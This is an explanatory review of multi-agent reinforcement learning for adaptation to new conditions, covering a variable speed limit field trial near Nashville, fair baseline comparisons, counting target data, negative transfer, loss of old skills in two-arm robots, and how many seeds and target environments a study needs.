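Field trials of traffic signals are rare, partly because they need both the traffic authority's approval and detailed performance data from the site (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, 2026). A team led by Yuhang Zhang at Vanderbilt University has run a field trial of variable speed limits, using 67 controllers on 17 miles of motorway near Nashville. The controllers went live in March 2024 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*).

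Eight agents learned a shared policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road, which then controlled all 67 speed-limit signs without retraining. Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour for each sign, based on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen for the next sign ahead. Fixed rules correct any choice that breaks the road authority's requirements.

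Over six months, the signs posted the policy's choice unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the corrections came from 12 signs on stretches with a lower maximum speed, which the shared policy did not account for. Without those signs, the figures rise to about 98% in both directions, but in peak hours, when the choices matter most, they are 93% westbound and 87% eastbound.

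Under the learned policy, the signs showed the minimum limit 88.6% of the time when drivers were about to meet traffic slower than 30 miles per hour. An older rule-based controller, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs, would have done so 74.4% of the time. False warnings were equally rare for both, at under 2%. These figures come from roadside cameras that track individual vehicles. Measured with the coarser radar data that the policy itself uses, its success rate would have been 98.0%, so testing a policy with its own sensors can overstate its performance. When unexpected congestion formed, the policy responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older controller.

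The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can operate on a real road for months and give better warnings than the rules it replaced. Nobody trained a policy on the road itself, so the trial can't show how much performance was lost in leaving the simulator. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same deployment, measures the mismatch between simulated and recorded data and reports that the policy is robust to it.

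The changes in crash numbers are harder to attribute to the learned policy. Crashes at times when the signs showed reduced limits, or would have shown them, fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes at other times rose from 23.6 to 26.5. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the "after" period began in June 2023, when the variable limits first went live under the rule-based controller, and the learned policy set the limits for only the last three and a half months of that year.

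## Whether the comparisons are fair: rival methods, data budgets and error bars

Experimenters can run any number of rival methods in the same simulated target environment, which they can't do on a real motorway. The comparison is informative if the methods differ in only one respect and use the same amount of target data.

### What each rival isolates

Suppose the two users on the channel trained at packet rates p of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and learned that only one of them should send. They now have to work at p = 0.35, where it is better for both to send.

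| Team | Deliveries per slot at p = 0.35 |
|---|---|
| Untrained: each user sends half its packets at random | 0.289 |
| Trained but not adapted ("one sends") | 0.350 |
| Adapted by estimating p from ten slots | 0.437 |
| Best achievable | 0.455 |

The unadapted team's return is the baseline for judging adaptation, and the best achievable return is the upper limit. Adapting gained 0.087 of a possible 0.105, or 83% of the gap between them. The adapted team reached 96% of the best return, but the unadapted team already reached 77%, so a reader who sees only the first figure might credit adaptation with all of it. A method can also finish below the baseline, as MetaLight did on two of its five traffic patterns.

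Comparing an experienced team with one trained from scratch in the target environment shows how much earlier experience helps, if both teams get the same target data and use the same learning algorithm. With enough data, training from scratch also gives an upper limit on performance to compare against, so a paper has to state how long the from-scratch team trained.

Comparing a multi-task policy with one trained the same way on a single source measures the benefit of training on several sources together. Researchers can measure the benefit of changing the weights by comparing a fine-tuned team with one that has the same trained policy but keeps its weights frozen and receives the same target data as an input. Each of GSAC's three rivals differed from it in more than one of these respects.

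Papers sometimes use the same name for different rival methods. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five papers on offline learning, in which a team learns only from recorded runs. All five compared their own method with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings. The five versions differed markedly, and most of the papers gave few details. Formanek and colleagues then tested two versions that would both fit the name. One did better in a battle of eight marines against eight, the other in a battle of five against six.

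They also trained simple baselines on the original recordings and compared them with the published scores. On 35 of 47 datasets, a simple baseline matched or beat the best published result. "Matched" includes cases where a statistical test found no clear difference, which is more likely when results are noisy. But the simple baselines often won by a wide margin, so in those cases the published methods had beaten only weak versions of their rivals.

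### Counting target data

The fairest way to measure a data budget is to count runs in the target environment, whatever the method does with them. The count should include runs that a team uses to estimate a domain factor or update weights, and runs that the experimenters use to choose a step size, a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) or a stopping time.

Suppose each method may use 20 runs in the target environment. A team that estimates p can spend all 20 on the estimate. If a fine-tuning team tries five step sizes for 20 runs each and keeps the best, it has used 100 runs. It could stay within the budget by giving each step size four runs, or by choosing the step size without any target runs, holding out each source domain in turn and adapting to it with each step size.

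The choice of when to stop training can reverse a ranking. In one of the battles that Formanek and colleagues used, a version of conservative Q-learning was ahead of behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, after 25,000 training steps but had fallen behind by 50,000. Researchers who can test the policy in the environment can stop at the better point, but then they are using data that a purely offline method doesn't have. None of the five papers controlled for how much of this testing went into tuning.

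*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends tuning all baselines with the same computing budget, but practice still varies. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tuned four algorithms that learn action values by searching over learning rates and exploration schedules at three problem sizes. For three actor-critic algorithms, including MAPPO, it started from an existing library's settings and did no such search for each environment. A performance gap between the two groups could therefore reflect the difference in tuning.

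Following the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues exactly would also exceed a few-trajectory budget. It requires 32 test episodes after every 10,000 training steps, or 6,400 episodes over the default two million steps, and the final score comes from the best policy found during training. This is reasonable when a team trains and is tested in the same simulator. In a new target environment, those 6,400 episodes would count as target data because they help choose the policy.

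Readers also need to know how the team used its budget, and Hu and colleagues note that claims of generalisation often leave this unclear.

### Meta-learning against fine-tuning

Meta-learning seems a natural choice because it trains policies to adapt from a few runs. The simpler alternative is to train a policy on multiple tasks, then fine-tune it in the target environment.

*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared the two approaches for single agents that learn from images, using levels of a platform game, robot-arm manipulation tasks and Atari games. Multi-task training followed by fine-tuning matched or beat three meta-learning methods, and it was simpler to train and needed less compute.

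Their test differs from adapting to a new packet rate in three ways. It gave the agents much more data, with two million steps on each new platform level and 100,000 on each new Atari game. Two of the three meta-learners, PEARL and RL², kept their weights fixed on the target tasks, as their original designs require, so the comparison partly measures the value of updating weights at all. The target tasks were also new tasks, such as a different Atari game, rather than the same task with different parameters.

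That last difference may explain why PEARL, which infers a description of the task from recent experience, failed to improve on the new robot tasks. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different that a single image could distinguish them, so PEARL never had to learn to infer anything from experience. Packet rates are the opposite case, since no single slot reveals p. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that much earlier work found meta-learning effective for variations of one task, which they consider an easier problem.

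A year later, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, tested adaptation to parameter changes with very little data. They made 154 variants of three simulated robots by changing a limb's mass or length, a joint's range, or the friction with the ground. In each target variant, the learner had to imitate a policy already trained there, given 1 to 50 of that policy's trajectories. The table gives the imitation error for two of the robots, so lower is better.

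| Target trajectories | Hopper, fine-tuning | Hopper, meta-learning | Walker, fine-tuning | Walker, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Meta-learning had a clear advantage with one trajectory but almost none with ten. On the third robot, the reported errors with one trajectory were 0.12 for fine-tuning and 0.01 for meta-learning. The 0.01 may be a misprint, because meta-learning's error with ten trajectories was higher, at 0.028.

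The fine-tuned policy, however, had trained in only one standard environment, while the meta-learner had trained on many variants. To separate the effect of training variety from that of the learning algorithm, Patacchiola and colleagues included a multi-task policy, which trained on the same variants as the meta-learner and was then fine-tuned in the target environment like the first policy. With one trajectory it did about as well as meta-learning or slightly better, and with 25 or 50 it was the best method overall. The early advantage of meta-learning therefore came mostly from the variety of its training data. Without the multi-task policy, that advantage would have appeared to come from the meta-learning algorithm.

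Patacchiola and colleagues tested the multi-task policy on a new kind of change, not just new values of a familiar one. In each round, they trained on three kinds of change and tested on the fourth, so a policy might meet altered friction for the first time in the target. But the test measured how closely a policy copied a competent one, not its return. The recordings also showed good behaviour in the target, which a team that has to make its own recordings would not have.

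More recent work has not settled the question. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports results for both multi-task and meta-learning methods on a set of robot tasks, but its multi-task methods build on one base algorithm and its meta-learners on two others, so a difference in scores could come from the base algorithm or from the type of training. It also reports that current meta-learners do better when only a task's parameters vary than when the type of task is new. *METTA* (2026) compares a new meta-learner with baselines from four families of meta-learning, which can show which meta-learner adapts best but not whether a fine-tuned multi-task policy would have adapted as well. According to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), meta-learning relies on training tasks that cover the kinds of variation the agent will meet later.

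All of these comparisons use single agents. Based on them, the main baseline for a team that has to adapt to a new packet rate is a multi-task policy trained on the same sources as the proposed method and then fine-tuned.

### When earlier training makes things worse

Training in the source environment can leave a team worse off than no training, which is called negative transfer. For example, a team that learned "both send" at p = 0.2 delivers 0.32 packets per slot when it moves to p = 0.8, while two untrained users who each send half their packets at random deliver 0.48. An experiment can detect negative transfer only if one of the compared methods starts from scratch.

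In *ASALT*, Akula, Perepu and colleagues (2026) looked for negative transfer in StarCraft battles and designed a method of the same name to avoid it. The method trains a new team in the target and lets it draw on the frozen networks of teams from earlier battles. Small networks called adapters translate the target's observations and full state into a form the old networks can process. The outputs of the old networks' inner layers then feed into the new team's networks with weights adjusted during training, so the new team can learn to rely less on an unhelpful old policy.

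In the hardest test, the old teams came from a battle of 10 marines against 11, and the target was the corridor map, which requires different tactics. The table shows how many steps in the target each method took to reach 80% of its own final reward, along with each method's final win rate.

| Method | Target steps, in millions | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASALT | 2.89 | 0.89 |
| DANN | 7.87 | 0.77 |
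| From scratch | 8.87 | 0.89 |
| LA-QTransformer | 11.81 | 0.71 |

LA-QTransformer, an earlier method for transferring between battles with different numbers of units, learned more slowly than a team trained from scratch and ended with a lower win rate, which is negative transfer on both measures. DANN, which Akula and colleagues adapted from work on single agents, learned faster than training from scratch but finished with a win rate 12 points lower, so it would look like a success if only speed were measured.

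The measure of speed also favours methods with low final win rates. A team that ends at 0.71 is timed only until it reaches about 0.57, while one that ends at 0.89 is timed until it reaches 0.71. A single threshold for all methods would have been fairer and would probably have made LA-QTransformer look even worse.

ASALT avoided negative transfer and saved training time, but it reached the same final win rate as training from scratch. It also needed far more than a few trajectories. On the corridor map it took 2.89 million steps, which is more than 7,000 battles even if each lasted 400 steps. The easiest transfers between battles took around 50,000 steps.

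In a smaller experiment, Akula and colleagues changed a physical parameter by doubling the speed of the prey in a game of tag. ASALT took about 4,700 steps to reach the 80% mark, and training from scratch took about 22,200. At the game's usual 25 steps per episode, that is roughly 190 and 890 episodes. They compared ASALT only with training from scratch here, so the result shows that experience with slower prey helped, but not that adapters work better than ordinary fine-tuning.

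Some of the figures should be treated with caution. Two tables report the transfer from a battle of three marines a side to a map with two types of unit, but LA-QTransformer learns faster than training from scratch in one and more slowly in the other. The step counts in the two tables also differ by a factor of ten. The corridor results don't have this problem, but the reported standard deviation for training from scratch is 0.01 million steps on a mean of 8.87 million, which is unusually small for ten separate training runs.

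### Two robot arms and the loss of old skills

A team can also adapt well to the target but then do worse in its old environment. If fine-tuning at p = 0.8 turns "both send" into "one sends", the users deliver as many packets as they can at that traffic level. When traffic falls back to 0.2, they deliver 0.20 packets per slot instead of 0.32. A policy with frozen weights that takes an estimate of p as an input doesn't have this problem, but a test in the target alone doesn't measure that advantage.

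Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *Residual Denoising Enables Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination on Demand*. They started with a policy that controlled a single robot arm and could either move a tray and return it, or wipe a surface with a sponge. The new task required two arms, each running a copy of the policy with only its own camera. One arm had to lift the tray away, wait while the other wiped underneath, and put it back. The shift is the addition of a second arm rather than a change in physics, and the arms learned from demonstrations instead of rewards.

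The starting policy is a diffusion model, which produces a sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The method that Dong and colleagues propose, ALTER, freezes this model and trains a smaller network to correct it:

adapted prediction = frozen prediction + correction

The correction is trained on two-arm demonstrations, where the frozen policy's output plus the correction has to match the demonstrated movements, and on recordings of the frozen policy working alone, where the correction has to be zero. The robot receives no signal that a partner is present, so it has to learn from the images when to change its behaviour.

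ALTER had three rival methods. One fine-tuned the whole policy on the two-arm demonstrations alone, and another fine-tuned it on those demonstrations mixed with the recordings of the old tasks. The third trained a policy from scratch on the same mixture. The table gives success rates in percent with 20, 40 and 60 two-arm demonstrations.

| Method | New two-arm task | Old single-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
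| ALTER | 35.0 / 71.5 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 97.5 / 97.0 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed data | 33.0 / 59.5 / 63.5 | 46.0 / 82.5 / 82.5 |
| Fine-tuning, two-arm data only | 29.5 / 50.5 / 58.5 | 20.0 / 34.0 / 25.0 |
| From scratch, mixed data | 13.5 / 28.0 / 59.0 | 32.5 / 44.5 / 61.0 |

The original policy succeeded in 97% of the old tasks. After fine-tuning on two-arm data alone, the robot failed every test of moving the tray and returning it by itself, at every data budget. On the new task, this policy was only 3.5 to 9 points behind the one fine-tuned on mixed data, so testing only the new task would have missed most of the difference between them.

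The advantage of fine-tuning on mixed data over training from scratch on the new task depends on the data budget. It was 31.5 points with 40 demonstrations but only 4.5 points with 60.

With 20 demonstrations, ALTER scored two points higher than fine-tuning on mixed data. Each score comes from 200 test episodes, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points and the two methods are effectively tied. With 60 demonstrations, ALTER led by 23.5 points, which is far too much to come from the choice of test episodes. The results have no error bars for repeated training, so part of that lead could still come from a lucky training run.

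Dong and colleagues also used target data beyond the demonstrations. For each method, they saved nine checkpoints and kept the one with the highest success rate over 40 episodes of the two-arm task. If each checkpoint had its own 40 episodes, choosing a policy trained on as few as 20 demonstrations took 360 trials. They then measured the chosen checkpoint on new episodes, which avoided the inflated score that comes from picking the best of nine. If nine equally good checkpoints each had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would overstate it by about 12 points on average.

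On real robots, two arms had to open a box, put a toy bird inside and replace the lid. With 69 two-arm demonstrations, ALTER and fine-tuning on mixed data each succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and training from scratch succeeded in 13. ALTER therefore did not repeat the large lead over fine-tuning that it had in the simulated task. It again retained old skills better, succeeding in 59 of 60 single-arm trials, compared with 47 for fine-tuning on mixed data.

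### What audits of published results found

Multi-agent research papers often omit error bars. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative teams, published from 2016 to 2022, and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Many didn't report how often they tested their policies or over how many episodes. Around 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of test environments can affect which method looks better. The original StarCraft study had concluded from 14 maps that QMIX was better than VDN. When they kept only six of those maps from the same data, two from each level of difficulty, QMIX's advantage in final performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Such a selection is typical in published work.

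Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) repeated the audit in *How much can change in a year?* for 29 papers published between April and December 2022. Reporting had not improved. The share of papers that gave details of their evaluation runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%. The figure for measures of spread went from 33.8% to 31%. This seems to be the share of papers that report no such measure, since the earlier audit found that a third of papers reported no uncertainty, although the text reads as if it were the share that report one.

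*Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) follows better practice by treating the training run, not the episode, as the unit for its statistics. It averages each trained policy's results over 200 episodes and computes confidence intervals from five pairs of runs. However, it does not adjust those intervals for its 60 main comparisons. If two methods were equally good in all 60, a 5% test would still be expected to find about three differences.

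Small numbers of runs also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) concluded that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, can't be trusted with fewer than about 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. Running that many would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing, whereas Gorsane and colleagues ask for ten seeds.

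### More seeds cannot replace more targets

In a study of adaptation, even 100 seeds would not show how much the average depends on which environments were tested. The bootstrap that Gorsane and colleagues recommend resamples the training runs within each task but keeps the set of tasks fixed, so its interval covers only how the average might change with new training runs in the same environments. A claim about adapting to new conditions needs an estimate of how the average might change in other environments. The intervals in Kim and colleagues' tests against scripted enemies also left out this uncertainty.

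Suppose a method's score varies between targets with a standard deviation of 15 points, because some targets are harder than others. Within one target, it varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the experimenters pick T targets at random and train S separate seeds for each, the standard error of the average score is

√(15²/T + 10²/(T · S))

| Targets | Seeds per target | Total runs | Standard error |
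|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 240 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 3.7 |

Using ten times as many seeds barely reduces the error, because it affects only the second term. With three targets, the first term alone contributes 8.7 points. Spreading the same 240 runs over 30 targets cuts the error by two thirds. Testing 24 targets with one seed each gives a more precise average than testing three targets with 80 seeds each, and takes a tenth of the runs.

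With three targets, the experimenters also can't reliably estimate how much results vary between targets. An interval that allows for this has to extend about 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of about two. With eight seeds per target, the interval extends 38 points in each direction for three targets and about six for 30 targets.

The formula assumes a new training run for each target, as when a team trains from scratch in each one. A method like GSAC trains once in the sources and can then use the same policy in every target. If a run goes badly, its scores may be low in every target. Adding targets won't average this out, so the study needs enough seeds as well as enough targets. In the extreme case, where the whole 10-point variation between runs is shared across targets, the standard error with 30 targets and eight seeds is 4.5 points instead of 2.8.

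Comparing two methods is easier than measuring one, because both can be tested on the same targets. If a hard target lowers both scores equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across targets, and each method's runs have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds. With three targets and eight seeds per method on each target, the standard error of the average difference is 4.1 points. With 30 targets, it is 1.3 points. Published tests of adaptation can therefore support a ranking of methods better than they can support any single score, but a ranking based on three targets is still uncertain.

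Some readers will care only about a single target, such as p = 0.65. For them, the variation between targets doesn't matter. Eight seeds then give a standard error of 3.5 points, for a result that applies only to p = 0.65.

A guarantee for new environments has to account for the limited number of runs in each environment and the limited number of environments sampled. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) provide such a guarantee for any policy, however it was trained. They use repeated runs to find a score that the policy very probably exceeds in each sampled environment. They then count the environments where this score passes a chosen threshold, and use the count to calculate how often the policy would pass the threshold in new environments.

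The number of environments limits what such a calculation can show. Suppose a policy passes in every environment tested, with unlimited runs leaving no doubt about those results. With three environments, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence only that the policy would pass in at least 37% of new ones. With 30, the figure is 90%. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a somewhat looser bound. Their experiments in a small grid world used 200 environments with 1,000 runs in each.

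Both this guarantee and the standard errors above assume that the tested environments are a random sample from the same distribution as new ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the case of a different distribution to future work. An experimenter picked the packet rates of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 by hand rather than at random, so neither calculation predicts how the same policy would do at 0.95.
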